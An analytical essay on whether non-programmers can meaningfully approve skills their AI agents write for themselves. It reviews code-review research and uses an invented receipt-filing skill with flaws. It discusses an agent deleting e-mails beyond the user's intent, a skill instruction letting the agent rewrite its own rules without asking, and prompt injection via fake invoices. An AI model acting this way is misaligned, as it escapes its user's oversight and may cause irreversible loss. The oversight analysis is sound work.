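# Can non-expert users meaningfully review the code their AI agent writes to extend itself?

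## How an agent extends itself and what the user is asked to approve

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program that runs the model in a loop. The program sends the user's request to the model, the model replies with an action, and the program carries it out and returns the result so the model can choose the next action. In *Building Agents That Build Themselves*, the blogger hugobowne calls this "an LLM calling tools in a loop", where an LLM is a large language model and a tool is any action the program offers it. Four tools are enough for a general-purpose agent: read a file, write a file, edit a file, and run a typed command on the computer. With these, the agent in hugobowne's demonstration tidied a messy desktop by listing the files, working out a folder structure and moving everything into place.

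An agent that can write files can also extend itself. An extension is anything the agent writes and keeps that changes what it can do later, whether code, instructions or settings. Extensions spare the user from explaining the same job every week, but they are hard to oversee because the person who is supposed to approve them often cannot read them.

Programmers have long checked each other's work through code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change before the project accepts it. The reviewer usually looks at a diff, which shows the lines the change adds and removes. Diffs work well when most of a file stays the same, but a new extension has no earlier version, so its diff is the entire extension with every line marked as added.

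### One act of self-extension

Pi is a small coding agent by Mario Zechner. It became widely known through OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger's personal agent, which people talk to through a chat app and which went viral in January 2026. OpenClaw's *Pi integration architecture*, a documentation page from May 2026, describes Pi as embedded directly in the product. OpenClaw has since moved to its own runtime. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime architecture*, that runtime still accepts "pi" as an old alias, and OpenClaw still uses Pi's toolkit for terminal interfaces.

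In *Pi*, the developer Armin Ronacher (2026) explains the idea the two projects share. Someone who wants Pi to do something new doesn't have to look for an add-on: "You ask the agent to extend itself." He describes the process roughly as follows.

1. The user describes what is missing, or points the agent to an existing extension and asks for something similar with changes.
2. The agent consults the documentation and examples that come with Pi and writes the code.
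3. Pi reloads the code while the session is still running.
4. The agent tests the result. If something fails, it edits the code, reloads and tests again, until the extension works.
5. The extension stays on disk, ready for later sessions.

The reloading step can be very simple. In hugobowne's version, the program checks before each step whether the file that defines the agent's tools has changed and reloads it if so, which means saving the file is enough to install a tool. The agent wrote a tool for creating time-stamped notes and used it in the next step. It also deleted its own command-line tool from the file and promptly lost that tool.

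This loop doesn't require anyone to read code. Ronacher reports that his agent wrote all the extensions he shows, to his specifications, and that he throws skills away when he no longer needs them. But he is an experienced programmer and can open any of these files when something looks odd. Chris Eidhof's agent, described in *Self-Forking Agents*, adds a review step. It copies its own code, changes and checks the copy, and then opens a pull request, a proposed change that a person can inspect as a diff before merging it. This is ordinary code review, which assumes that the reviewer can read code.

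### What a skill contains

The most common package for an extension is a skill, a folder containing an instruction file and, optionally, scripts. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have adopted it. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md. This file starts with the skill's name and a description of what it does and when to use it, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The format does not restrict these instructions. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents, and templates or other material.

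An invented example will serve from here on. A self-employed translator who travels a good deal asks her agent to take over the filing of receipts. The agent writes itself this skill:

```
receipt-filing/
    SKILL.md
    scripts/
        file_receipts.py      (140 lines)
```

The SKILL.md is short:

```
---
name: receipt-filing
description: Saves receipts from e-mail as PDFs, sorted by month,
  and lists them in the expenses sheet. Use when the user
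  mentions receipts or expenses.
---
1. Run scripts/file_receipts.py on mail received since the last run.
2. Report how many receipts were filed and the total amount.
3. If a receipt does not fit these rules, add a rule for it
   to this file and continue.
```

The skill has three flaws.

- **Flaw A.** The script misreads foreign dates. It takes 03/04/2026 on a hotel bill from Lisbon for 4 March, when the hotel meant 3 April, and files the bill under the wrong month.
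- **Flaw B.** After saving each receipt, the script deletes the original e-mail.
- **Flaw C.** The third instruction lets the agent add new rules to its own skill file without asking.

Flaws A and B are in the Python code, while Flaw C is in plain English and reads like a sensible way to handle awkward cases.

When a session starts, the agent sees only the name and description of each skill, about 100 tokens (word fragments) apiece. It reads the full SKILL.md when a task seems to match, and opens other files only as needed. It can run a script without reading it, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the script's output then comes back to the model. So an agent that files receipts in November may not see the code it wrote in June. If the translator asks what the skill does, the agent may well answer from the description unless it opens the script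 first.

### Approving a skill and approving a command

Approving a skill is different from approving a single command. Coding agents such as Claude Code ask by default for approval of almost every command they run, according to the developer Simon Willison. Each request shows the command and covers one action that happens immediately, so a user who approves the deletion of one named file has a fair idea of what will follow.

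The same written instructions can produce different actions on different days, because a language model interprets them afresh each time. Scripts are more predictable, and Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) recommends them for work that needs "the deterministic reliability that only code can provide". Eidhof found his skill much more reliable once he had moved nearly all the code out of the text and into scripts. Ronacher has a skill that "hopefully" gets Pi to use one Python package installer instead of another, and he backs it up with code that intercepts calls to the unwanted one. Pi's *Skills* page warns that the model can also fail to load a relevant skill. A user who cannot program can read only the instructions, which are the less predictable part of a skill.

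Approving a skill also gives it a standing authorization, which stays in force across sessions until the user withdraws it. Li and colleagues describe a "consent gap" between what the user looks at when approving a skill and what the skill may do afterwards. The user isn't asked again in new sessions, and the permission covers every action the skill may later call for, however drastic or irreversible. The permission also still applies if the skill's content changes, because it is tied to the skill's identity and not to the version the user saw. Their analysis mainly covers skills that people install from elsewhere, but a home-made skill in the same format loads in the same way.

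An extension also has authority, meaning the files, accounts, network access and actions it can reach when it runs. Li and colleagues write *A* for the set of all actions available to the agent and *D* for the smaller set that a skill declares. The user reads about *D*, but approving the skill grants access to all of *A* unless the program running the agent imposes its own limits. In the example, *D* is reading mail, saving PDFs and updating a spreadsheet, while *A* also includes deleting mail, sending it, and whatever else the agent can do on that computer. The format has an optional field, "allowed-tools", for listing the tools a skill may use, but the standard doesn't require programs to enforce it. Claude Code takes the field into account, but Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ignores it.

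How much *A* contains depends on where the skill runs. Li and colleagues note that the same skill can run in isolation on Anthropic's servers but with the user's full privileges under Claude Code. Claude Code now offers isolation as an option. Sandboxes (enclosed environments that block any access the user has not granted) and binding manifests (lists of the authority an extension asks for) can narrow the gap, but the skill format requires neither.

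### Strangers' extensions and home-made ones

Most of the alarm about skills is about those that people download. Anyone can publish a skill, and the major marketplaces don't require a security review. Li and colleagues cite a scan of 42,447 skills that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, and a February 2026 campaign that compromised at least 1,184 skills in a single marketplace. Anthropic advises installing skills only from trusted sources and thoroughly auditing any others, starting with the bundled files. For a user who cannot read those files, only the advice about trusted sources is of much use.

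A skill that the user's own agent wrote has no hostile author, which removes the largest worry, but it can still go wrong for more ordinary reasons.

The agent may have misunderstood the request. Zechner (2025), in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, reports that many agent-written contributions to Pi were closed or revised because the agents "couldn't fully grasp what's needed". Models have improved a great deal since then, but even a better model has no access to a wish the user never expressed. Flaw B could easily start this way, because "Get the receipts out of my inbox" can mean either copy them or remove them.

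The agent may also simply make a mistake, as in flaw A, where the request was clear and the code is wrong.

Text that the agent has read may also have influenced what it writes. *Run Pi safely*, a guide by Pi's developers, warns that files, comments and command output can all steer the model, which is known as prompt injection. This weakens the distinction between skills written by the user's own agent and skills written by strangers. A receipt-filing agent reads e-mail from anyone who sends it. With flaw C, a sentence in a fake invoice could become a rule in the skill file, under an approval that the translator gave months earlier for something else.

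### Who approves, and when

A non-expert user here means someone who uses an agent but cannot read code well enough to predict what the code will do. The definition concerns only code; the translator, for example, knows far better than her agent which receipts matter and whether the tax office might want the original e-mails.

The number of such users will probably grow. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) covers a September release that made OpenClaw easier to install. *A Piece of PI* (Luebken, 2026), a conference talk about building Pi into other products, works towards an e-mail sales assistant. Users of that kind of product may never see a coding-agent interface.

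What these users are asked to approve has changed within a few months. In June 2026 OpenClaw announced a feature that made every new skill start as an inactive proposal, which the user could accept, send back for changes or skip. OpenClaw's blog post *Skill Workshop* gave a good reason for this: a user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill carries its mistake into future work. The post also conceded that generated work is "often almost right".

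By October the default had changed. According to an unofficial guide, also titled *Skill Workshop*, version 2026.10.4 let a background process create and edit the agent's own skills without asking, and a beta release later that month removed the proposal step altogether. According to the current documentation, OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, the step has returned as an option, but changes still take effect immediately by default, and OpenClaw saves the previous version so the user can undo them. Users who switch to "propose" mode get drafts from the background process instead, with changes to existing skills shown as diffs.

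An undo button is worth having, and many people will probably use it more readily than they would read a diff. But it only restores the skill's earlier version and doesn't reverse what the skill has already done. The translator could remove flaw B with one click and still be missing three weeks of e-mail.

### What counts as meaningful review

A review is meaningful if the user's decision depends on what the extension does, so that an approved extension is less likely to be harmful. This requires three things.

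**The user can grasp what is at stake.** She can do this without following the code, but she needs to know that the skill deletes e-mails, that they may be impossible to recover, and that the permission has no end date. If she believes she is approving a filing routine, she has not made a decision about deletion.

**The verdict separates good extensions from bad ones.** Suppose that a share *p* of the extensions an agent proposes are harmful, and that the reviewer refuses a share *d* of the harmful ones and a share *f* of the sound ones. Among the extensions she approves, the harmful share is then

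*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

This is smaller than *p* only if *d* is larger than *f*. If one extension in ten is harmful, a reviewer who refuses half of the harmful ones and a tenth of the sound ones brings the harmful share down from 10% to about 6%. A reviewer who refuses half of each kind leaves it at 10% and also loses half of the useful extensions. Studies of review report two closely related figures, the detection rate (the share of the defects present that a reviewer finds) and the false alarm rate (*f* above, the share of sound changes that a reviewer rejects).

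**A refusal has effect.** OpenClaw's June design met this condition because an unapproved proposal never loaded. The loop Ronacher describes fits it less well, because the agent runs the new code to test it. If the agent tests the receipt script on the real mailbox, flaw B does its damage before anyone asks the translator for approval.

Some developers of these systems doubt that review is the right way to make them safe. Zechner calls the protective measures in other coding agents "mostly security theater" because an agent that can write and run code can get around them, and Pi has no permission prompts. Pi's developers likewise warn that reviewing changes does not create a security boundary. This seems right about attackers, and it is a strong reason to limit what an extension can access. Review still matters, though, because somebody or something has to notice the mistakes that these limits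 don't prevent. Even a perfectly confined receipt skill needs access to receipts, and it will still put the Lisbon hotel in March.

The three flaws test the conditions in different ways. Flaw A's stakes are easy to grasp, but the defect is hard to see, at least in the code. Flaw B takes up one or two lines. The translator could judge it instantly if someone told her about it, but a programmer couldn't judge it for her, since some people do want their inbox emptied. Flaw C is the only one she could find by reading, and perhaps the easiest to approve without much thought. It is close to OpenClaw's current default, in which an agent that finds one of its own skills misleading corrects it immediately. If she approves flaw C, she gives up her say over every later rule, because she won't be asked again.

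## How many defects trained reviewers find

The translator could pay a programmer to read the receipt skill for her. What that programmer would find is a rough upper limit on what she would find herself, since someone who cannot read code is unlikely to do better with the same diff. Researchers have measured how well professionals review code for about fifty years. The reviewers' results range from very good to rather poor, depending a good deal on how they worked and whether anyone had told them what to look for.

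### Formal inspection

The best figures come from a much more elaborate procedure than what most programmers now call code review. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described it after about three years of use. A good-sized team has four members: the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, a tester, and a moderator who runs the meeting and preferably comes from an unrelated project.

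Each member first studies the material alone, along with lists of the errors that recent inspections found most often. The team then meets, and one member explains the logic aloud, covering every branch at least once, while the others look for errors. They note each error without discussing how to fix it, because Fagan thought a team works best with one objective at a time. The author then corrects the errors, and the moderator checks the corrections. If the corrections affect more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again. Sessions last no more than two hours, since most teams find fewer errors after that.

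Inspection takes a lot of skilled labour. At Fagan's rates for a business program, four people would spend a total of about two hours preparing for and inspecting the translator's 140-line script. At his rates for operating systems, they would spend about eight.

Fagan judged an inspection by its detection rate, the share of all errors that it found. The total isn't known at the time of the inspection, so he included errors found later. For one program at the insurance company Aetna, design and code inspections together found 38 errors per thousand lines. Tests of the program's individual parts found another 8, and acceptance testing and six months of use found no more, so the detection rate was 82%. In a systems-programming project, design and code inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

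Fagan warned against treating such results as representative, and the totals omit errors that nobody noticed. Still, several trained people reading closely seem able to catch most of the defects in a program, including defects like flaw A. Fagan's sample error list, for example, includes code that copied the wrong bytes of a longer field into the current-year field.

### The lighter review that replaced it

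Most programmers no longer inspect code this way. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), explain that inspections were too cumbersome and slow for many organisations. By one estimate they cite, scheduling alone wasted 20% of inspection time. In lighter, tool-based review, the author posts a change, and colleagues read the diff when it suits them and comment beside the lines. There is usually no meeting, and nobody has to walk through every branch.

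Bacchelli and Bird studied this kind of review at Microsoft by watching and interviewing 17 developers, surveying 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorting 570 comments from 200 discussions. Among both the programmers and the managers, 44% said the main reason for doing reviews was to find defects. Only 78 of the comments (14%) were about defects. Most of these pointed out small logic errors, and five concerned security. Another 165 comments suggested improvements, such as making the code more readable or removing lines that did nothing. One senior developer reported seeing quite a few reviews in which someone commented on the formatting but missed a security problem.

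Percentages like these cover only the comments reviewers wrote, so they don't show how many defects the reviewers missed. A low count of defects could mean that the code was good, but the people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed explained it differently, saying that understanding a change is the hardest part of reviewing it. A reviewer who only partly understands the code can still object to a variable's name, but programmers in the survey rated finding defects as the task that requires the most understanding.

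*Does the Modern Code Inspection Have Value?* (Siy and Votta, 2001) had already found the same pattern in more formal reviews. In that study, 60% of the issues reviewers raised concerned maintainability, meaning how easily other programmers can understand and change the code. These issues had little or nothing to do with how the software behaves when it runs. According to *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009), another 18% were defects that would make the program fail, and 22% were false positives, where the code was fine. Without the false positives, about three quarters of the findings concerned maintainability.

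Mäntylä and Lassenius then checked this on nine reviews at a software company and 23 by groups of students. They counted a defect as functional if it could make the system fail when the code runs. After they removed false positives, maintainability defects made up 77% of the findings at the company and 85% among the students. In both settings, the programmers had tested their code before the review, which presumably removed some functional defects.

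A company that expects to maintain a program for ten years has good reason to want such findings. Mäntylä and Lassenius add that looking for them makes little sense in software that nobody will develop further. The translator's skill falls between these cases, since her agent will probably edit the script again and tangled code may cause it to make mistakes. But tidier code won't restore her lost e-mails, and the defects that could hurt her are a minority of what reviewers usually report.

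### Experiments with planted flaws

To find out what reviewers miss, security researchers have planted defects, known as seeded faults, and checked who noticed them.

For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues recruited 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. The change was about 140 lines long, like the translator's script, and came in two versions. One contained an SQL injection, a well-known flaw in which a program pastes whatever a user types straight into a database command, so an attacker can type commands of their own. The other let employees buy extra days of holiday without checking that the number was positive, so an employee who bought minus five days would receive money instead of paying it. Reviewers needed only the change itself to spot either flaw.

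At first the participants knew only that they were reviewing code. Of the 80 people whose code contained the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Of the 66 whose code had the missing check, only 14 (21%) did. The researchers then told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. On the second look, 13 of the remaining 28 people in the SQL group found the flaw, but only 7 of 52 in the other group did. The other 60 participants (41%) never found it, even after being told there was one. The second look was optional, so some of them may not have tried hard. Others mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers had planted to check that people were making an effort, for the vulnerability.

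Participants who spotted the SQL injection often said that it was a common flaw or that they had met it before. The missing check has no such textbook example, but it is much easier to explain to someone who doesn't program. If asked, the translator would see at once what is wrong with buying minus five days of holiday, but she couldn't find the problem by looking at a line of Java that multiplies three numbers.

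### Telling reviewers what to look for

In the follow-up study *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave the warning before the review instead of after it. They asked 150 people to review 160 lines of code for registering users of a web service. The code had two flaws. It could write users' personal details into an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm long known to be weak.

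The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. The first received no special instruction. The second was told that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two received the same instruction as the second, along with a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general items, and the other's had seven items, all relevant to the code. Both checklists included items that pointed to the two flaws.

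| What the reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the leaking log | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Instruction to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction was only a few sentences long, but it made a large difference. Without it, 8 of 33 reviewers (24%) found at least one of the flaws. In the other three groups together, 84 of 117 (72%) did, which is three times the share. Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the number of reviewers who found a flaw divided by the number who didn't.

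Uninstructed reviewers often said they had been thinking about other things, such as the structure of the code. A few didn't consider security their job, and one assumed that somebody else would assess it separately. A user who approves an agent's skill may well assume that the agent, or the company that sells it, will check the skill's security.

Adding a checklist to the instruction did not significantly improve the results. A checklist can remind reviewers to check whether an algorithm is safe, but they still need to know enough to judge it. Many participants who missed the weak algorithm despite having a checklist said they lacked the knowledge to recognise it. One considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice.

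The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from checklists, because each group had only about 40 people. It also doesn't show how a checklist performs alone, because everyone who had one also had the instruction. Fagan's inspectors used checklists too, but they also had a moderator and a meeting, and they studied the errors that previous inspections had found. Fagan believed people had to be "taught or prompted" to find errors. Braz and colleagues' results support prompting, at least for people who have already been taught.

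### Experience and false alarms

Long experience seems to help less than one might expect. In the 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues found no significant effect of years spent programming. The type of flaw did matter, as did how often people had reviewed code in the past year and whether they thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code.

A 2013 experiment had a similar result. Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and two other common types. Unlike the participants in the holiday experiment, these developers knew from the start that they were doing a security review. None found all seven vulnerabilities, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective.

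Unlike the two experiments by Braz and colleagues, the 2013 experiment also covers complaints about code that is fine. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Reviewers who find many defects may therefore do so partly because they object more readily, and not only because they are more skilled. A user who can't tell a real problem from a false one would have to either believe all their objections or ignore them all.

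### What an approval is worth

The translator wants to know how far she can trust code that has passed review, but a detection rate only measures how often reviewers catch bad code. She can use the earlier formula for the harmful share of approved extensions, which applies to flawed changes of any kind.

If 10% of changes are flawed and a reviewer detects 30% of the flawed ones with no false alarms, she catches 30 of the 100 flawed changes in a batch of 1,000. She approves the other 70 along with all 900 sound changes, so the share of flawed changes falls from 10% before review to 7.2% (70 of 970) among those approved. A review of this quality is worth doing if it takes little time and effort, but it would be a mistake to treat the code as safe afterwards.

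The rates from the experiments can go into the same formula, still with 10% of changes flawed and no false alarms. This assumes that a reviewer who finds a flaw always refuses the change.

| Detection rate | Where it comes from | Flawed share of approved changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Leaking log, no instruction | 9.7% |
| 21% | Missing check on holidays, no warning | 8.1% |
| 46% | Leaking log, with instruction | 5.7% |
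| 61% | Weak algorithm, with instruction | 4.2% |
| 82% | Fagan's inspections at Aetna | 2.0% |

The last row is only a rough comparison, because Fagan's figure covers many errors of different kinds and two separate inspections. False alarms make all the figures worse. If the reviewer with a 30% detection rate also rejects a tenth of the sound changes, 8.0% of what she approves is flawed.

A change can also have more than one flaw, as the receipt skill does. If a reviewer has an independent 30% chance of finding each of three flaws, she has a 66% chance of finding at least one, which is enough to send the skill back, but less than a 3% chance of finding all three. The agent would then fix the flaws she pointed out and return the skill with any others still in it, and by then she might feel fairly confident about it.

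### More than one reviewer

Adding reviewers is the obvious remedy, and Fagan's teams relied on it. If each of *k* reviewers has a chance *d* of finding a defect, and they work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*.

If each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding a defect (*d* = 30%), two reviewers have a 51% chance that at least one of them finds it, four have a 76% chance, and it takes seven to get above 90%. A user reviewing alone (*k* = 1) has only the 30% chance. She also has nobody to overrule her when she objects to a harmless change, though a group may reject more of these changes than she does. If four reviewers each independently reject 10% of sound changes and any of them can block a change, together they reject 34%.

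The formula probably overestimates how many defects groups find, because some defects are hard for everybody. Suppose each reviewer finds 60% of the easy defects, which make up half the total, and nobody finds the rest. The average detection rate is still 30%, but four reviewers now find 49% of the defects instead of 76%, and adding more reviewers can never raise that above half. The missing check on holidays may have been one of these hard defects for many participants. The formula also overestimates what groups of AI reviewers find if they share blind spots.

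*SeRe* (2026), a paper on security-related review comments, describes an analysis by Thompson and Wagner of 3,126 open-source projects. They found that thorough review correlated strongly with fewer vulnerabilities, but the number of reviewers made little difference. This is only a correlation, and projects may well assign more reviewers to riskier code, which would hide a real benefit from adding reviewers. Still, it fits the suspicion that two cursory reviews can't replace a careful one.

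### Strangers' code and short sessions

The experiments may have been unfair to the reviewers. Participants reviewed code from an unfamiliar program in a single online session, with nothing at stake except a five-dollar donation to charity. Programmers at work usually know the project and have to deal with the consequences of a mistake.

Reviewers may do better when they know the code, have more at stake and spend more time. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of the programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that people who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more detailed. Braz and colleagues concede that higher stakes might make reviewers more attentive. In the 2022 experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the leaking log.

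In other ways, though, the experiments favored a high detection rate. The change was short and self-contained, and it definitely contained a flaw. Many people opened the study and gave up before the end, so those who finished were probably keener than average. Reviewers who know their project well also miss things. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), who studied the operating system Chromium OS, note that many open-source projects still discover large numbers of vulnerabilities after release despite mandatory review. *SeRe* cites research finding that only 1% of review comments in Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, dealt with security. So a good team reviewing its own code may do better than the 21% detection rate for an unfamiliar type of flaw, but I wouldn't expect it to come near Fagan's 82% without something like Fagan's effort.

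The objection hardly matters for the translator, because neither she nor any programmer she might hire wrote her agent's script, and she will probably want to spend only minutes on it. AI-generated code may also take more work to review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. This could mean that the code is harder to follow, or just that reviewers trust it less.

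### What carries over to someone who cannot read code

These detection rates come from people who write software, so they don't apply to non-experts. For a defect visible only in the code, such as flaw A, a non-expert's detection rate from reading the diff must be close to zero. Such defects will then be about as common in the changes she approves as in the changes the agent proposes, even if she refuses more often.

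The effect of the instruction carries over only in part, because it relied on knowledge that the participants already had but were using for something else. A programmer told to "look for anything that destroys data" would have a decent chance of noticing the line in the receipt script that deletes e-mails, but the translator would not, however carefully she searched. Warning her that a script may be dangerous would worry her, but all she could do about it is refuse the script. A checklist wouldn't help her with the code either, if it didn't even help professionals who lacked one particular piece of knowledge.

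She could probably find flaw C, however, in a few seconds if someone told her to look for any sentence that lets the skill change its own rules. These experiments didn't test that, and I'd want to see it measured before relying on it. But the same kind of prompt worked for the programmers, and she can read this text.

The translator also knows what she expects the receipt skill to do, which a hired reviewer doesn't. Fagan counted as an error anything that keeps a program from producing the "expected or previously specified results", and his inspectors had design documents that set out those results. The receipt skill has only the sentence or two that the translator typed, so a programmer who noticed flaw B would have to ask her whether it was a defect.

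## How the size and order of a change use up a reviewer's attention

In the experiments by Braz and colleagues, reviewers missed planted flaws in changes of 140 to 160 lines. An agent's extension can be many times that length, and the person reviewing it may have no more time. A popular rule of thumb among programmers is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time and to stop after about an hour. Most of the evidence for this rule comes from one company.

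### The Cisco study

For ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers at Cisco reviewed every change to the company's conferencing software before adding it to the shared code. They held no meetings and commented on diffs in Smart Bear's browser-based tool. Smart Bear analysed the 2,500 reviews, which covered 3.2 million lines, and summarised the results in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*.

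Its main measure was the number of defects reviewers found per thousand lines. This number fell steeply in changes of more than 200 lines, so Smart Bear recommends a limit of 200 lines and a maximum of 400. It also advises reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and suspects that anyone going faster than 1,000 isn't looking at the code at all.

The one-hour limit is partly arithmetic, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour take an hour. It also has some outside support. *A Developer Does a Little Code Review*, a chapter in Oram and Wilson's *Making Software* (O'Reilly, 2010), describes reviewers who found about one defect every ten minutes until the 60-minute mark, when their pace suddenly dropped. The book credits this pattern to research published in 2000, not to Cisco.

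Smart Bear had a stake in the outcome. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the lighter process saved four hours per review compared with formal inspection and found as many defects per line. But nobody at Cisco formally inspected the same software for comparison.

More seriously, defects found per line doesn't measure what share of the defects reviewers caught, because nobody knew how many the code contained. Suppose a reviewer finds six defects in a 200-line change and six in a 400-line change. She found half as many per line in the longer change, but if it contained only six, she missed none. Long changes may well have fewer defects per line, for instance when they are mostly copied or moved code. The average Cisco review covered 1,280 lines, so some changes must have been far above the recommended maximum.

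Very short changes distort the measure in the other direction. One defect in a 20-line change counts as 50 per thousand lines, while one in a 400-line change counts as 2.5. According to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a critical blog post that quotes the original study, Smart Bear didn't fully trust the defect records in its own tool, so it counted defects in a random sample of 300 reviews instead. Reviewers had found no defects in 61% of those. With so many reviews at zero, a few short changes with one defect each could account for part of the steep fall.

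The blog post also points out a tension within the results. In 94% of reviews, whatever their size, reviewers found fewer than 20 defects an hour, and Smart Bear concluded that the hourly rate was roughly constant. The number found per line is simply

defects per hour ÷ lines per hour.

If reviewers find defects at the same hourly rate however long the change is, they can find fewer defects per line in long changes only by reading them faster. Yet the study found no clear link between length and reading speed. The advice to read slowly is better supported. At 15 defects an hour, the rate Smart Bear tells people to expect, someone reading 300 lines an hour finds 50 defects per thousand lines, and someone reading 600 finds 25.

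### How the rule spread

Some writers now repeat the 200-to-400-line rule without mentioning these problems. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, a blog post about one team's experience, cites the Cisco study as a reason to worry about the growth of the team's average pull request from 232 lines to 817 with AI.

*Modern Code Review*, an online textbook chapter, says that reviewers detect 66% to 75% of all defects in changes of 200 to 400 lines. The chapter attributes this apparent independent confirmation to a study of 212,687 pull requests, *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale* (Mariotto, Adriano and colleagues, 2025), but the study's abstract gives no defect counts for changes of any size. According to the abstract, a language model scored the quality of those pull requests against six software-engineering competencies, and 38 professionals rated model-written descriptions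 of pull requests.

Even a correct figure of that kind wouldn't support the rule. If a project receives most of its code in changes of 200 to 400 lines, most of its defects will turn up in those changes too, however well people review them. The main evidence for the rule is therefore still from Cisco. The rule seems a sensible guess at how much a programmer can read carefully in one sitting, but the evidence for an exact boundary is weak.

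### Larger changes on GitHub

A much larger study, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, September 2026), measured size in files instead of lines. It analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. All the pull requests changed at least two files and had passed review.

Each additional file in a pull request cut the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. This reduction compounds, so adding ten files would multiply the odds by about 0.40. A file with a 50% chance of a comment in a three-file change would have about a 29% chance in a thirteen-file change, and a file with a 20% chance would drop to about 9%.

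A reviewer may read a file carefully and leave no comments because they found nothing wrong. Rahman and colleagues therefore also looked for latent bugs, which are defects the reviewers missed. They counted a file as having one if the next pull request to change it was a bug fix, which they recognised by words such as "fix" or "crash" in the programmer's notes. The share of files with a latent bug rose slightly, from 56.7% for the first file in a pull request to 61.5% for the thirtieth.

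More than 60% of files in pull requests of two or three files had a latent bug by this measure, as did more than 59% of files in pull requests of over twenty. The share was lowest, at 35.1%, in pull requests of exactly ten files, so smaller changes were not always safer. Rahman and colleagues suggest that reviewers may not see enough of the surrounding program to judge very small changes, while very large ones exhaust their attention.

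Other explanations are possible. A two-file change is often a quick repair, and a file that needed one repair may soon need another, however well someone reviewed the first. The researchers didn't adjust for how complicated each file was or how often people changed it. Their measure is also loose, since it counts 57% of the files they followed as having a latent bug, and a bug fix may concern a much older defect or a new requirement. The result is a good reason not to trust small changes automatically, but it is weak support for aiming for ten files.

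The fall in comments is easier to accept, because measuring it doesn't require guessing which defects a reviewer missed. But more comments weren't associated with fewer later repairs. Files with latent bugs were somewhat more likely to have received a comment, so reviewers may have noticed that something was difficult without finding the bug.

### First and last files

Most review tools list the files in a change alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether file order affects what reviewers find. In the experiment, 106 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed five files of 44 to 63 lines each. The first and last files each contained a planted defect, and the researchers swapped those two files for about half of the participants.

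One defect was in a shop's discount rule. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got 10% off, but the code gave the discount only to levels 3 and 4. When this file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the defect. When it came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did, so the share who found it fell by about 40%. The odds of finding it fell by 64%, which other papers, including the one by Rahman and colleagues, have misreported as a difference in likelihood.

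The other defect was a missing command that made the program apply a second surcharge to parcels for the UK. 52% of participants found it when it was in the first file and 43% when it was in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. Position may therefore matter more for some defects than for others, but the experiment included only two defects, too few to determine which.

Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09. Yet about three quarters of them thought a defect's position hadn't affected whether they found it. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that attention fades as people work down a list, or that the earlier files fill their working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind during a task.

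Many developers worry about the order in which review tools show files. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers in 67 countries. Only 10.2% considered the default alphabetical order the best, 57.6% said it made them switch between unrelated parts of a change more often, and 63.9% were concerned that it might make them miss bugs. Two thirds wanted tools that group related files or let them choose the order. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), which Rahman and colleagues cite, found that reviewers already departed from alphabetical order when commenting on 44.6% of more than 23,000 pull requests.

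An agent that names its own files also decides their alphabetical order. The receipt skill has only two files, but its SKILL.md is a short list, and the last item is flaw C, which lets the agent add rules without asking. The participants in these studies weren't reading plain instructions, so the effect might be weaker for a list like this. Still, an agent could easily put any step that deletes something, sends something or changes the agent's own rules at the top of what the translator sees.

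### Notes and labels on the code

Authors can also direct a reviewer's attention by explaining their changes. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author added notes before the review started. Reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes, most often none and never more than 30 per thousand lines.

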